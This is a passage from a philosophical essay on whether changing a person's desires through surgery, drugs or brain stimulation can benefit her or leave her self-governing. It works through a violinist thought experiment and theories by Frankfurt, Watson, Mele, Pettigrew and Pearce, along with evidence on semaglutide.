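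Heathwood suspects that we are reacting to the pill, to how long Faith has wanted to go into space, or to the glamour of being an astronaut, so he removes these one at a time. First, he supposes that Faith would come to prefer staying a pilot if she just thought about it a little longer. It seems odd to call that a mistake. Then he imagines Riesen, who has to paint his house white or grey. Riesen now prefers white but would prefer grey if he kept thinking, and he will always be glad of whichever colour he picks. Dorsey's principle seems to imply that he should stop thinking and pick white.

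Heathwood is right about Riesen, but house paint is mostly a matter of taste, like Byrnes's preference for chocolate ice cream. The violinist's wish for an audience may be closer to Byrnes's love for his children. To find out, she would have to ask herself whether she minds the thought of a future in which she neither plays nor misses it.

Deliberating longer is also less like taking the pill than Heathwood suggests. He stipulates that Faith learns nothing new from the extra thought, but being a pilot comes to appeal to her while she is thinking about being one, whereas the pill could just as well make her want to be a dentist.

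Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, tries to explain the reaction to Faith without changing the desire theory. A realistic person would have desires that the story leaves out. Faith probably wants to keep the desires that are central to who she is and to have a meaningful life, and doesn't want anyone to alter her mind artificially. The pill would frustrate all of these desires, so she would lose more than her wish to go into space. This explains well why ordinary people would refuse the pill. It works less well if only the desires she still has count, because the clinic could remove the hidden desires along with the rest. St. Jules also avoids Yu's explanation by stipulating that the new desires outweigh the hidden ones.

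Yu also criticises Dorsey's view that we never have a prudential reason to change what is good for us. A man who wants to be taller but can't grow would be better off if he could be content with his height. Someone with no musical talent who wants to be a violinist would have a miserable career, but she would be happy and solvent as an engineer, so it would surely be good for her to come to want engineering. But the grass clinic's surgeon can use the same argument if the lawn would make the real violinist happier than performing does.

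*The Desire Machine*, an unsigned manuscript, takes this reasoning to its limit with a device that makes anyone who enters it want everything that actually happens. Her desires are never frustrated again, but she loses any motive to act and becomes lethargic. A desire theory based on her later desires implies that she should enter. The manuscript proposes that satisfying a desire benefits us more when the desire is more *fitting*, meaning that its object is more desirable. Wanting the world's injustices to happen is not fitting, so satisfying that desire does her little good.

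This deals with the machine, but only by accepting that some things are more worth wanting than others, regardless of what anyone wants. The manuscript grants that this departs from a purely subjective theory, though it lets what is fitting to want vary between agents, as dog food is fitting for a dog to want. We would then have to know whether grass is fitting for a woman to want after the operation. If her new brain makes grass fitting for her, as a dog's nature makes dog food fitting for a dog, the surgeon's case is as strong under this theory as under a purely subjective one.

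### Growing up and new attachments

The third row of the table leaves out every desire that exists only because of the choice. This excludes both the thirty years of wanting grass and the thirty years of wanting concerts that she will have if she refuses. Only what she has wanted up to now counts, which favours concerts by 80 to −80. St. Jules calls such views *preference-affecting*. On these views, satisfying preferences is good, but creating satisfied ones is neutral. He argues that such a view must count the old desires as frustrated and must not let the new ones fully make up for that. Without the first condition, the view would imply that the clinic does no harm by deleting a desire it doesn't wish to satisfy.

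Christoph Fehige, who defended a view of this kind in 1998, imagines that someone paints the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and gives a woman called Kate a pill that makes her wish that this tree were red. It is hard to believe that anyone has done Kate a favour. The same goes for Parfit's drug, since each later injection fulfils a desire that the first one created.

These views have trouble explaining how people benefit from satisfying desires they acquire during their lives. Music lessons gave the violinist a desire to give concerts that she didn't have as a small child. If creating and satisfying a desire adds nothing, the lessons benefited her only so far as they served desires she would have had anyway, such as to please her parents or be good at something. Decades of concerts that she loved would then add little to her life. The same problem arises for a man who didn't want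 children and now adores his daughter.

Counting only the desires that exist at the moment of choice makes the problem worse. As *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* points out, an early foetus doesn't want anything, but a mother who drinks heavily can still harm the child it becomes. A view that counts the desires the child will have in any case can explain this harm, because the child will want to be healthy whether or not the mother drinks, but it can't explain the music lessons.

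Judging every change by the desires that came before it has a similar defect. *The Desire Machine* argues that on this view nearly every change of desire is irrational, so we should never have abandoned what we wanted as children. That is an exaggeration, since an agent can welcome a change that serves its present goals, and many children want to grow up. A reply in the discussion of St. Jules's post notes that people who change their preferences by practice usually have a preference for doing so, as a violinist might want to enjoy her scales. But many good changes serve nothing the person wanted beforehand, as when becoming a father unexpectedly changes what a man cares about.

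St. Jules mentions a compromise that he doesn't accept, in which a change is good for someone only if the new satisfactions exceed the losses by a wide margin. Under this standard, becoming a father or taking music lessons could be good for someone, but taking most preference-changing pills would not be. Rewiring someone to love counting blades of grass could also be good for them, if they enjoyed it enough.

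### Whether the concert or the satisfaction has the value

Perhaps the mistake in all three rows is adding up satisfactions. The violinist goes on stage because she wants to give a concert, not because she wants one more satisfied desire. *Value Based on Preferences* (Rabinowicz and Österberg 1996) discusses two ways of understanding a morality based on preferences. On the *satisfaction* view, the value lies in someone preferring something and getting it. On the *object* view, it lies in the thing she prefers. Rabinowicz defends the object view and Österberg the satisfaction view, as Rabinowicz (1996) explains in a short Swedish version of the paper.

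The object view explains why the violinist doesn't regard grass as a replacement. If she cared only about having satisfied preferences, any satisfied preference of equal strength would do as well. Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, makes the same point with Ronnie, who wants to dance. The dancing itself appeals to him. His desire explains why dancing is good for him, but it isn't part of what is good.

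But this leaves open which of a person's desires make their objects good for her. Van Weelden observes that the object view and its rival may agree completely about how well off anyone is. If her present desires make their objects good for her, concerts are good for her until the operation and grass is good for her after it, and the table doesn't change.

Rabinowicz's version goes further, because present preferences can cover situations in which nobody has them any more. McNaughton and Garrard (1996) discuss his example of people who want the rain forests to survive even if a time comes when no one cares about them. On the object view, the forests' survival would be valuable even then. In the same way, the violinist may want to go on playing for people even if she loses interest in it. McNaughton and Garrard object that this is no longer a theory of how well anyone's life goes, since it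 allows a world that satisfies nobody's preferences to be valuable. Their objection seems right. Suppose the violinist now prefers counting grass, but the orchestra holds her to her old contract and makes her perform every night. Her listeners might enjoy it, and she would have approved a year ago, but she is bored, and it would be strange to say that her life is going well.

### Sour grapes

A person's desires can also come to fit her circumstances without surgery. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), uses the fable to explain *adaptive preferences*, which shrink to match what a person can get through a process she neither controls nor notices. He uses the idea to criticize utilitarians who measure welfare by how far people get what they want. If the fox no longer wants the grapes, keeping him away from them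 does not reduce his welfare by their measure.

The fox decides that the grapes are sour, but he still likes sweet ones. A closer case of adaptive preference is a violinist who fails every audition and gradually comes to feel that she never much cared for concerts. Her contentment is poor evidence that she lost nothing. Elster contrasts this with learning from experience. Someone who has tried both the city and the country and prefers the country will still prefer it when she is free to move back to the city. Adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the options return, so if an orchestra offered the violinist a job, she might discover that she had wanted one all along.

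Elster also distinguishes adaptive preferences from character planning, in which people deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. Hedonic rewiring at a clinic would be a fast form of character planning. The patient knows what is happening to her and why, so she isn't deceiving herself. Yu's man who can't grow taller and a violinist who had lost the use of a hand could both do this knowingly.

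The grass operation differs from both because it removes a desire that she could still fulfil and gives her one with no connection to her circumstances beyond being easy to satisfy. The new desire would also persist if those circumstances changed. A full hall and a free evening wouldn't bring back her old love, though they might for the violinist with sour grapes.

The danger Elster describes returns when one person controls both the options and the rewiring. Suppose the manager cancels all the violinist's concerts, then pays for an operation that stops her wanting any. She chooses the operation knowingly, and given her situation she may be right to. If we count only the desires she still has, the two acts together leave her better off than when she was performing. An observer who compared her only with her frustrated self a week earlier would also conclude that the manager had helped her.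 The comparison has to include the life she would have had if he had left her concerts alone.

### Choices that imagination can't assess

So far the violinist has known how much she would enjoy counting grass. L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), argues that for some major life decisions we can't know this beforehand. An experience may teach a person something she couldn't have learned any other way, as a first taste of durian does. It may also change what she cares about most. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it does both. Her examples include having a first child and, in a thought experiment, becoming a vampire.

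Paul considers a familiar way of deciding, in which a person imagines what each outcome would be like for her, judges how good that would be, and takes the probabilities into account. If an outcome is transformative, she can't judge how good it would be because she can't imagine what it would be like. A woman who isn't a parent can picture the broken nights but not what it would be like to love the particular child she would have, which is most of what she needs to know. The violinist can picture herself counting grass, but she will imagine the boredom she would feel with her current preferences.

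Someone considering the operation could ask people who have had it. All of them may say that it was marvellous, as Paul's vampires do, but the operation has also changed the people recommending it. Paul also thinks that someone who chose purely on other people's reports would be giving up on deciding for herself. Paul suggests choosing instead by whether we want to discover what the new life is like and who we would become.

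Richard Pettigrew replies that not knowing a value is an ordinary kind of uncertainty. If the violinist thinks the lawn is equally likely to be worth 9 or 3 to her later self, she can use the average, 6. Reports from former patients can help her set the odds. This answers the worry that no calculation is possible, but not Paul's concern about whose point of view it represents.

Paul's argument also matters less to people who care about more than how their lives will feel. The violinist knows the operation would end her concerts, and she can count that as a loss without knowing what delight in grass is like. Gandhi likewise doesn't need to imagine the pleasures of murder. A woman deciding whether to have a child faces a harder problem, because much of what she wants to know is how she would feel about someone who doesn't exist yet.

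### Giving each self a weight

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes that a person treat her past, present and future selves rather like members of a group with different opinions. Each self scores every possible life, and the person chooses the life with the highest weighted average score.

Suppose the violinist gives her past selves a weight of 0.2, her present self 0.3 and her future selves 0.5. The clinic offers her the lawn. She is also wondering whether to have a child. She is inclined against it now but would come to value it highly.

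| Life | Past (0.2) | Present (0.3) | Future (0.5) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the violin | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |
| Move to the lawn | 1 | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Stay childless | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Have a child | 4 | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |

She refuses the lawn and has the child. The lawn is worth 1 + 9w, where w is the total weight of her future selves, and wins only if w is more than about 0.78. The child is worth 4 + 5w and wins if w is more than 0.4. If w is between 0.4 and about 0.78, she can accept a new attachment without accepting every pill, which none of the three rows in the earlier table allowed in general.

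However, her result depends on the numbers as much as on the method. If the clinic could make grass worth 16 to her later self, the lawn would score 8.5 and beat the violin. Someone also has to establish that the grass counter's 10 represents as much as the violinist's 10 would. The same problem arose in comparing artificial agents with different goals.

It is also unclear how to set the weights. Pettigrew considers giving more weight to selves that have more in common with the present one. That would give less weight to the grass counter, who shares almost nothing with the violinist, but also to the adult a young child will become. Past selves may have a different kind of claim if the person now benefits from their sacrifices. The violinist gave up her summers to practise when she was twelve, and it is reasonable to feel that she owes that younger self some concerts, though few people would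 let their twelve-year-old self choose their career.

An average of this kind is a more plausible measure of welfare than either the old desires or the new ones alone. The grass counter's delight is some reason to think her life is going well, because she is the one living it. It isn't conclusive, since the clinic could have made her just as delighted by anything else. The violinist's loss is also real, even though nobody is left to feel it, and it is greatest for the desires she wanted fulfilled even if she stopped having them.

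None of these scores depends on who made the decision. St. Jules finds it odd to say that a change would be better for someone but that we mustn't force it on her, and asks what a rule against forcing it would be for. Yu's example of the untalented musician suggests an answer. Suppose her parents secretly gave her a pill that made her long to be an engineer, and she then had a much happier life than she would have had with the violin. They would have been right about her welfare, but she could still complain that they had decided for her what she would want.

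## Whether choosing one's own desires is self-government

If the would-be musician had knowingly taken the pill that made her want to be an engineer, she would have no complaint against her parents. Some philosophers go further and think that people can become more autonomous by choosing their own desires. The argument is most persuasive for targeted rewiring, which would make the violinist enjoy her scales:

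1. A person governs herself to the extent that she acts on the desires she wants to act on.
2. The violinist wants her desire to practise to get her out of bed, but on many mornings it doesn't.
3. Targeted rewiring would make that desire effective.
4. So targeted rewiring would make her more self-governing.

### Frankfurt's three addicts

The first premise draws on Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which uses "will" for the desire that actually moves a person to act. If the violinist wants to practise but stays in bed, her will is the desire to stay in bed. A *second-order volition* is a desire that a particular desire should be one's will. The violinist has one, because she wants to act on her desire to practise. Other second-order desires are not volitions. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving in order to understand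 it, while hoping that it never leads him to take the drug.

Frankfurt compares three addicts, none of whom can resist the drug.

- The *unwilling addict* hates his addiction. He fights every craving and always loses.
- The *wanton addict* doesn't care which of his desires wins. He may reason cleverly about how to get the drug, but he never asks whether he wants the craving to move him.
- The *willing addict* is delighted with his addiction. If the craving began to fade, he would try to revive it.

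The unwilling addict's will isn't free, because it isn't the will he wants. The woman with the thalamic electrode was in much the same position when she begged for limits on her access to it. The violinist has a mild version of the problem whenever she stays in bed, so Frankfurt's account supports giving her the treatment.

The willing addict shows how the treatment could go too far. Frankfurt thinks he takes the drug freely, since he acts on the desire he wants to act on. But his will isn't free, because he would act on the craving even if he didn't want to. If the clinic made the violinist's desire to practise irresistible, she would practise freely on most mornings, but she would also practise on a morning when she wanted to drive a friend to hospital instead. The desire has to be strong enough to get her to practise when she is sleepy, but not so strong that she can't set it aside when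 she wants to.

She also might not get exactly the will she asked for. She may want her love of concerts to motivate her to practise, whereas the clinic would make her practise because she enjoys scales. Similarly, a man who wishes he visited his mother out of love doesn't get his wish if he starts visiting because he likes her cakes. This is not an objection if the violinist doesn't mind why she wants to practise.

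### The regress and Watson's alternative

It isn't obvious why a second-order volition should have any special authority. Watson (1975) objects in *Free Agency* that it is only another desire competing with the others. Suppose the violinist wants to want to practise only because a strict teacher shamed her as a child, and she wishes she could get rid of the shame. She then has a third-order desire that opposes her second-order one. If the higher desire always counts as her own will, we have to ask whether she wants to have that one too, and so on without end.

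Frankfurt anticipated the objection that each desire would need a higher-order desire to endorse it, without end. He replied that when a person commits herself decisively to a desire, no question about higher orders remains. Watson finds this arbitrary, because refusing to ask further doesn't explain why the desire is her own. Frankfurt later compared the commitment to checking a sum. Someone who has checked it carefully and is confident of the answer can reasonably stop, even though she could check again. This is a better answer, but it makes the commitment reasonable because she has considered whether what she desires is worthwhile, so it no longer matters much whether the desire is first-order or second-order.

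Watson's own account starts from that judgement. He distinguishes valuing something from merely desiring it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without seeing any good in it. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends she would describe, in a cool and honest moment, as making up a good and defensible life. She acts freely when these values determine what she does, and unfreely when another motive stops her from acting on them.

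This also supports the treatment, without needing a hierarchy of desires. The violinist first judges that practice is worth doing, and only then wishes that she felt like doing it. But Watson warns that attitudes people absorb from their upbringing can feel like values. For example, someone may feel guilty about divorce even though she sees no reason to stay married. Similarly, the violinist may feel guilty about skipping scales but not think, on reflection, that a concert career is worth the work. In that case, the treatment would help her obey her old teacher rather than act on her own values.

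In a footnote, Watson considers people who try to cultivate or eliminate their own appetites. Their values may lead them to acquire a new desire, but the desire can persist after their values change. He compares this to jumping from an airplane. Someone who jumps for excellent reasons will keep falling even if she changes her mind.

Watson came to think his account described people as too rational. A person can wholeheartedly do something she doesn't judge to be best. The violinist might think she should accept a job with a famous orchestra, stay with her friends' struggling quartet instead, and not feel estranged from that choice. If a clinic then brought her desires into line with her judgement, it could remove a desire that was as much her own as the judgement.

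### A drug that quiets an appetite

Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, works somewhat like targeted rewiring because it suppresses appetite partly by acting on brain areas that signal hunger and fullness. Ryan and Savulescu (2025), in *The Ethics of Ozempic and Wegovy*, argue that prescribing it for weight loss can promote autonomy. They cite a two-year trial of 304 people in which those taking the drug lost an average of 15.2 percent of their body weight, compared with 2.6 percent for those on a placebo.

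*The ethics of Wegovy* applies Frankfurt's account to children who take the drug. Some people with obesity describe "food noise", a stream of intrusive thoughts about eating. By quieting it, the drug may help a child act on goals she has thought about and give her more room to think about them. In *A qualitative study of the mental health outcomes in people being treated*, all the people interviewed reported less appetite. They had hoped for this effect and were very positive about it, so they endorsed the change both before and after it happened.

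It is harder to tell whether the goal was the child's own. A girl who wants to be thin because her classmates bully her may fully satisfy Frankfurt's condition. On Watson's view, it matters whether she values being thin or has only absorbed other people's contempt. In the second case, the drug may still be good for her health, but it is less clear that it makes her more self-governing.

The drug may also change desires that nobody meant it to change. *Clinical review of how glucagon-like peptide-1 agonist obesity medications decrease sexual desire* cites emerging evidence that drugs of this type can reduce the desire for alcohol, cigarettes and sex. A patient who is glad to want fewer cigarettes may still regret wanting less sex. Even the intended effect, a smaller appetite for food, can be a loss. Watson points out that we value meals partly because we come to them hungry, and that most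 of us would be uneasy about living on tasteless capsules and never feeling hungry.

### Desires with the wrong history

For Frankfurt and Watson, whether a person governs herself depends on how her desires and values fit together now. John Christman and Alfred Mele think it also depends on how she came to have them.

Christman, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), holds that a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist its development while attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it. Her reflection must be minimally rational, unimpaired and free of self-deception. The violinist whose manager had her rewired in her sleep had wished for the result, but she would surely have resisted his way of bringing it about, so the new desire is not autonomous on Christman's account.

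This test is less clear when a procedure changes what a person would resist. A grass counter might reason calmly about the imposed operation afterward and find nothing to object to. To get the result most people expect, we have to ask whether the violinist, rather than the grass counter, would have resisted it.

Mele's best-known example, from *Autonomous Agents* (1995), concerns two philosophers. Ann works very hard because over the years she has come to value philosophy above almost everything. Beth is equally gifted but cares more about other things. Their dean wants more publications, so he hires brainwashers to give Beth the same values as Ann overnight. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy, examines her new values, and approves of them. If Ann is autonomous by Frankfurt's standard or Watson's, so is Beth. But Beth's devotion seems to be the dean's doing, and since their values are now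 the same, the difference must lie in their histories.

Mele concludes that a person is compelled to have a value, and so lacks autonomy with respect to it, if four things are true:

1. She acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her own mental life.
2. As a result, she is practically unable to get rid of it.
3. She didn't arrange the bypassing herself.
4. She has never had attitudes of her own that would support her identifying with it, setting aside any that someone implanted in the same way.

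In *Manipulated Agents* (2019), Mele describes a gentle woman, Sally, who wakes up with a murderer's values after a night of brainwashing and kills a neighbour. He thinks she isn't morally responsible. Frankfurt, by contrast, suggested in 1971 that if someone had deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict, both that person and the addict might be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. He compared this to a lamp with two switches, either of which will turn it on. If two people flick them at the same moment, each is fully responsible for the light.

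Frankfurt may be right that people who approve of their desires are responsible for acting on them, whatever caused those desires. But Beth could be responsible for the articles she writes and still have a grievance against the dean, who decided what she would care about. Sally is a harder case for Frankfurt's view, because very few people would blame her for the murder.

A defender of a historical account also has to explain why an ordinary upbringing doesn't make everyone like Beth, since parents shape children's values long before the children can assess them. Mele can answer that most upbringings leave people able to revise those values later. Genetic engineering raises a further problem, because an embryo has no capacities for self-control to bypass. If parents choose genes for a cheerful temperament, as Pearce expects they will, they don't do to the child what the dean did to Beth.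 Mele's test would rule out only later interference, but we could still ask whether the parents have made some of the child's values impossible to revise.

### Changing oneself for a reason

Mele's third condition exempts the violinist if she orders the procedure herself. His fourth also exempts her if the procedure is targeted rewiring, because she already wants to be keener to practise. Writers on enhancement often give consent similar importance. *Cognitive gene enhancements and the capitalist meritocracy* quotes David DeGrazia's view that changing a person's core traits is not obviously a moral problem if the person autonomously consents.

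But choosing a change doesn't guarantee self-government afterwards. A man who decides to get drunk is responsible for crashing on the way home, even though he had little control of the car by then. Likewise, we can hold the violinist responsible for ordering the electrode without concluding that she governs herself while she presses the button.

One might also object that a procedure bypasses the violinist's reason even when she chooses it. She would come to love scales because of what a surgeon did, not because she had found anything to love in them. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* draws a related distinction between methods that determine the result and those that facilitate it. It argues that voluntary uses of psychedelic drugs, virtual reality and AI that asks Socratic questions leave people room to engage critically with reasons. A drug that simply made the violinist love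 scales would determine the change, whereas one that calmed her dread of them would facilitate it by letting her discover whether they interested her.

The violinist, though, already knows why she should practise but still doesn't feel like it. An alarm clock also gets her out of bed without any new argument, and few people would say it undermines her autonomy. If she chose the aim for good reasons, using a shortcut to reach it needn't make her less self-governing.

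It matters more whether the new desire responds to reasons later. If a doctor told her that more practice would ruin her wrist, an ordinary enthusiasm for scales would normally weaken, or at least give way to her judgement. If the surgically produced enthusiasm kept her practising anyway, it would be a compulsion, even if her original decision had been sensible.

The speed of the change matters for a similar reason. Someone who learns to like practicing scales over five years has many chances to notice a sore wrist or a growing dislike of performing, and to stop. An operation that takes an afternoon gives her no such chances. But speed isn't bad in itself, since a good argument can change a person's mind in a minute. Slow change isn't always better either, because advertising can influence someone for decades without giving her any reasons.

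Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, combines several of these ideas into a set of conditions meant to be sufficient for autonomy. An agent who meets them can reflect rationally, makes reasonably accurate judgements about what is worth doing, responds to those judgements, knows the relevant facts, and has the right kind of history. Mogensen argues that an agent could meet all of them without any feelings. If that is right, changing how the violinist feels reduces her autonomy only if it interferes with her judgement or her ability to act on it. Other philosophers give emotions a larger role in autonomy. For human beings, the two views may differ little in practice, since our feelings affect so much of what we notice and do.

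Some critics worry less about autonomy than about authenticity, or being true to oneself. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* contrasts two views of authenticity. On an essentialist view, the true self is a set of stable core traits, which a person should alter as little as possible. On an existentialist view, being true to oneself means living by values that one has reflectively endorsed. The existentialist view favours the treatment if the violinist endorses practising. The essentialist view might imply that she should leave her laziness alone, which is an odd conclusion when she has spent years trying to overcome it.

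### Approval that comes with the procedure

Whatever the clinic does, it will want to report that its patients are satisfied. That report is less informative if they would have been satisfied anyway.

Say we have settled what it would mean for a procedure to serve the violinist well, and we think there is a 50 percent chance that it did. If 90 percent of patients approve of it when it has served them well and only 30 percent when it hasn't, her approval should raise our estimate to 75 percent:

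0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

Now suppose the procedure also makes people approve of it, so that 99.9 percent approve when it has served them well and 99 percent when it hasn't. Her approval then raises our estimate of the chance that it served her well only from 50 percent to about 50.2 percent. Regret would be much stronger evidence, and should lower the estimate from 50 percent to about 9 percent.

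Taking semaglutide doesn't seem to make people approve of it. Ryan and Savulescu report that 54 percent of reviewers on one drug-information website described a positive experience and 24 percent a negative one. Many of the critics complained of nausea or pain. People who post reviews aren't a random sample, but the complaints show that patients can still dislike the drug, so their praise is some evidence in its favor.

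Watson describes how a desire can colour a person's judgement while it lasts. A drinker who thinks at six that another round would be a bad idea may sincerely call it a good one at midnight, then think it bad again at breakfast. We discount the midnight opinion because it appears and disappears with the drink. When desire replacement is permanent, the grass counter never returns to a state in which she could check her approval without the new desire's influence.

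That doesn't entitle us to ignore what she wants. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* reports an argument that doctors should respect patients as they are after brain stimulation as well as before it. The grass counter's wishes may give her a claim to stay as she is, even though they aren't evidence that the operation was a good idea.

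### A lifetime without second thoughts

Pearce's eleventh reply to objections addresses the fear that his programme would make everyone an addict. He accepts that nobody who had experienced the bliss he describes would choose to give it up, and that losing it would be unbearable. But he thinks addiction is a problem only if it harms someone or if the supply might run out. He points out that we already depend on amino acids and vitamins, which we call food. He also argues that choosing one's own brain chemistry is as vital a freedom as any. According to Pearce, today's addicts want to stop only because the lows of their drugs outweigh the highs, whereas a person who opts permanently for bliss also opts for "a lifetime's freedom from second thoughts".

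One can read this as a release from inner conflict. The unwilling addict would be glad to end his struggle, and Frankfurt says someone whose second-order desires conflict badly enough may become a helpless bystander to her own actions. The violinist might also be glad never again to lie in bed arguing with herself about practicing scales.

One can also read it as the loss of a power to change one's mind. Second thoughts can be a torment, but people also use them to discover mistakes. A person can be free of the torment and keep the power. A happily married woman may never waver about her husband because he gives her no reason to, yet she would leave him if he became violent. A woman who would stay whatever her husband did is unable to have second thoughts, and she has lost some of her control over her life.

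Pearce's promise doesn't distinguish between these two women, but parts of his reply suggest the second. He says that there can be "no going back", and that anyone who investigates both ways of living will choose his. He is right that people who have never felt such bliss are poor judges of it, but the blissful may be poor judges too. He admits that people in euphoric mania are. If bliss impairs judgement as mania does, everyone who tries it will recommend it whether or not it is a mistake.

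The comparison with food doesn't remove this difficulty. Someone who depends on food can still discover that a particular food is making her ill and stop eating it, but to reject bliss she would have to find fault with it while feeling it. The gradients of well-being that Pearce prefers might protect the ability to revise one's desires better than a single unchanging high would. But he also remarks that some people want to get stuck in paradise.

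### Ulysses and the way back

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, with orders to tie him tighter if he begs for release. He begs, they obey his earlier orders, and the ship passes safely. Jon Elster made the story a standard example of how people can rationally restrict their own later choices.

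Pearce's permanent bliss differs from Ulysses' ropes in three ways, although in both cases a person decides in advance to prevent a change of mind. Ulysses had been warned that the song would distort his judgement, whereas a blissful person who had doubts might be seeing clearly. The ropes also restrained his body without changing his desires. Most importantly, the ropes were temporary, and Ulysses held the same view before and after the song, changing his mind only for the few minutes in between.

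Binding oneself permanently is more controversial. Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates. He intends to give the land to the peasants but fears he will grow conservative. So he signs a document that will give it away automatically and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her. In middle age he does beg her. He is not under a spell that will wear off and let him judge afterward which choice was his own. It is therefore unclear whether he is governing himself or being governed by his younger self.

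How much reversibility helps depends on whether the agent must ask to undo the change or to continue it. A clinic's promise to restore the violinist's love of music on request helps her very little, because once she has become the grass counter, she will never ask. A change that lapses unless she renews it helps her much more. She could take a drug that made her enjoy scales for six months, go without it for two, and then decide whether to resume it. Ryan and Savulescu note that patients can easily stop taking semaglutide, whereas most weight-loss operations are hard to reverse and one, the gastric sleeve, is impossible to reverse.

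During the break, the violinist would have her old judgement back, along with memories of life on the drug. Her opinion then would be better evidence than her opinion before or after a permanent operation, though withdrawal symptoms could make the drug seem more attractive than it was.

An automatic lapse works less well for desire replacement. The violinist could agree to count grass for a year and then return to music, but by December she would object to returning as strongly as she would have objected in January to losing her music for good. Restoring her old desires would override wishes that are by then sincerely hers. That seems justified after a short trial she agreed to, but much less so after twenty years.

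### Soma and who controls the supply

Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) describes a government that shapes its citizens' desires, conditioning them before birth and throughout childhood to like the work of their caste. As adults they take soma, a pleasurable drug that relieves any remaining discontent. When an outsider, John, throws a hospital's soma ration out of a window and tells the workers he is setting them free, they riot. The police restore order by spraying soma vapour.

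Many of these workers could pass Frankfurt's test, since they like the desires they have and wouldn't wish for others. The historical accounts better explain why they seem unfree. Their rulers began conditioning the workers before the workers could reflect, and designed the conditioning to stop them from questioning it later.

In his seventeenth reply, Pearce denies that happier people would be easier to rule. He says that depression goes with low status and passive submission, and that drugs like Prozac raise an animal's rank in its group and can make it refuse a subordinate role. So he expects people with better moods to be harder to exploit, although he admits that explanations linking one brain chemical to one behaviour are "travesties of the truth".

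There is some evidence for this. Michael Raleigh and colleagues (1991) removed the dominant male from 12 groups of vervet monkeys and gave one of the two remaining males a drug that affects serotonin. Males on drugs that increased serotonin activity became dominant, while those on drugs that decreased it became subordinate to their untreated rivals. In a small placebo-controlled trial, Wai Tse and Alyson Bond (2002) found that flatmates rated healthy volunteers as less submissive when the volunteers were taking the antidepressant citalopram.

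But rank is relative, so a drug that helps one monkey rise can't raise the whole group. Dominating one's neighbours is also different from resisting a government, and an ambitious official may be very useful to a dictator. At most, the evidence shows that better moods needn't make people docile, which doesn't rule out rulers finding or designing a drug that would.

Pearce also leaves part of the objection unanswered. If a government secretly made everyone bold and assertive, its citizens might be troublesome, but the government would still have chosen their characters for them. Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment*, describes an "objective attitude" in which we see a person as someone to manage or treat, not as someone to argue or quarrel with. The manager who rewires the violinist in her sleep takes this attitude towards her even if the rewiring benefits her.

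Dependence on a supplier is another problem. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. A government that supplied everyone's happiness would have similar power, even if it never threatened to withhold it. Pearce replies that addicts deprived of their drug are extremely rebellious. Huxley's workers do riot when they lose their soma, but they are fighting to get it back, and they go home when the police supply it.

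Genetic change would end this dependence, since nobody could cut off the supply, but it would be much harder to undo than a drug. The violinist may therefore have to give up the option of stopping treatment to make sure that nobody can take it away from her.

### The five procedures compared

The table applies the four accounts to the violinist's procedures. In all but two rows, she chooses the procedure knowingly and without pressure. In the other two, her manager has the operation done while she sleeps.

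| Procedure | Frankfurt | Watson | Christman | Mele |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrode | Unfree when she wants to resist the urge and can't | Unfree when she judges that she should stop and can't | Craving not her own if she would have resisted its growth | Not compelled, since she arranged it, but lacking self-control |
| Experience machine | Will as free as before | Unable to act on her values | Desires still her own | Desires still her own, but too deceived to run her life |
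| Baseline shift | No loss | No loss | No loss | No loss |
| Targeted rewiring | More freedom, if she can still stop | More freedom, if she can still stop | New desire her own | New desire her own |
| Targeted rewiring by her manager | As above | As above | Not her own if she would have resisted the operation | Not compelled, since she already wished for it |
| Desire replacement | Counts grass freely | Acts on her new values | New desire her own | Not compelled, since she arranged it |
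| Desire replacement by her manager | Counts grass freely | Acts on her new values | New desire not her own | Compelled, if she can't shed the new desire |

All four accounts support targeted rewiring if she chooses it and can still stop practising when she has reason to. They also allow a baseline shift that leaves her desires and judgement intact. On every account, something is wrong with the electrode once she is using it against her own wishes, but the accounts differ on what.

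Frankfurt's and Mele's accounts differ over the machine because it leaves the violinist's desires alone. Frankfurt says that a person who has unknowingly lost her freedom of action may have as free a will as ever. In the tank, the violinist can still resolve to practise and stick to her resolution, but she can't practise and doesn't know it. Mele thinks autonomy also requires adequate information, which seems right for anyone who wants to govern her life and not only her intentions.

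Christman and Mele disagree about targeted rewiring when her manager makes the changes. Mele's conditions depend on whether she already had attitudes that support the new desire, which she did, while Christman's depend on whether she would have accepted the way she acquired it. Both concerns are reasonable, since she may count the new enthusiasm as her own and still sue the manager for how it was produced.

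Perhaps surprisingly, no account of self-government rules out the grass counter's life if she chose it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that a person shouldn't be free to sell herself into slavery, because she would give up the freedom that justifies letting her choose. But a slave's owner thwarts her will, whereas the grass counter does what she wants and judges best. If she can still reflect and change her mind, she governs herself as much as the violinist did.

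She has lost everything the violinist cared about, and a violinist who still cared about it would be very unlikely to choose the operation. If she asked for it, a careful surgeon would want to know whether she was depressed, whether someone was pressuring her, and whether she understood that she would never want to play again.

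## What happened to patients whose wants were changed

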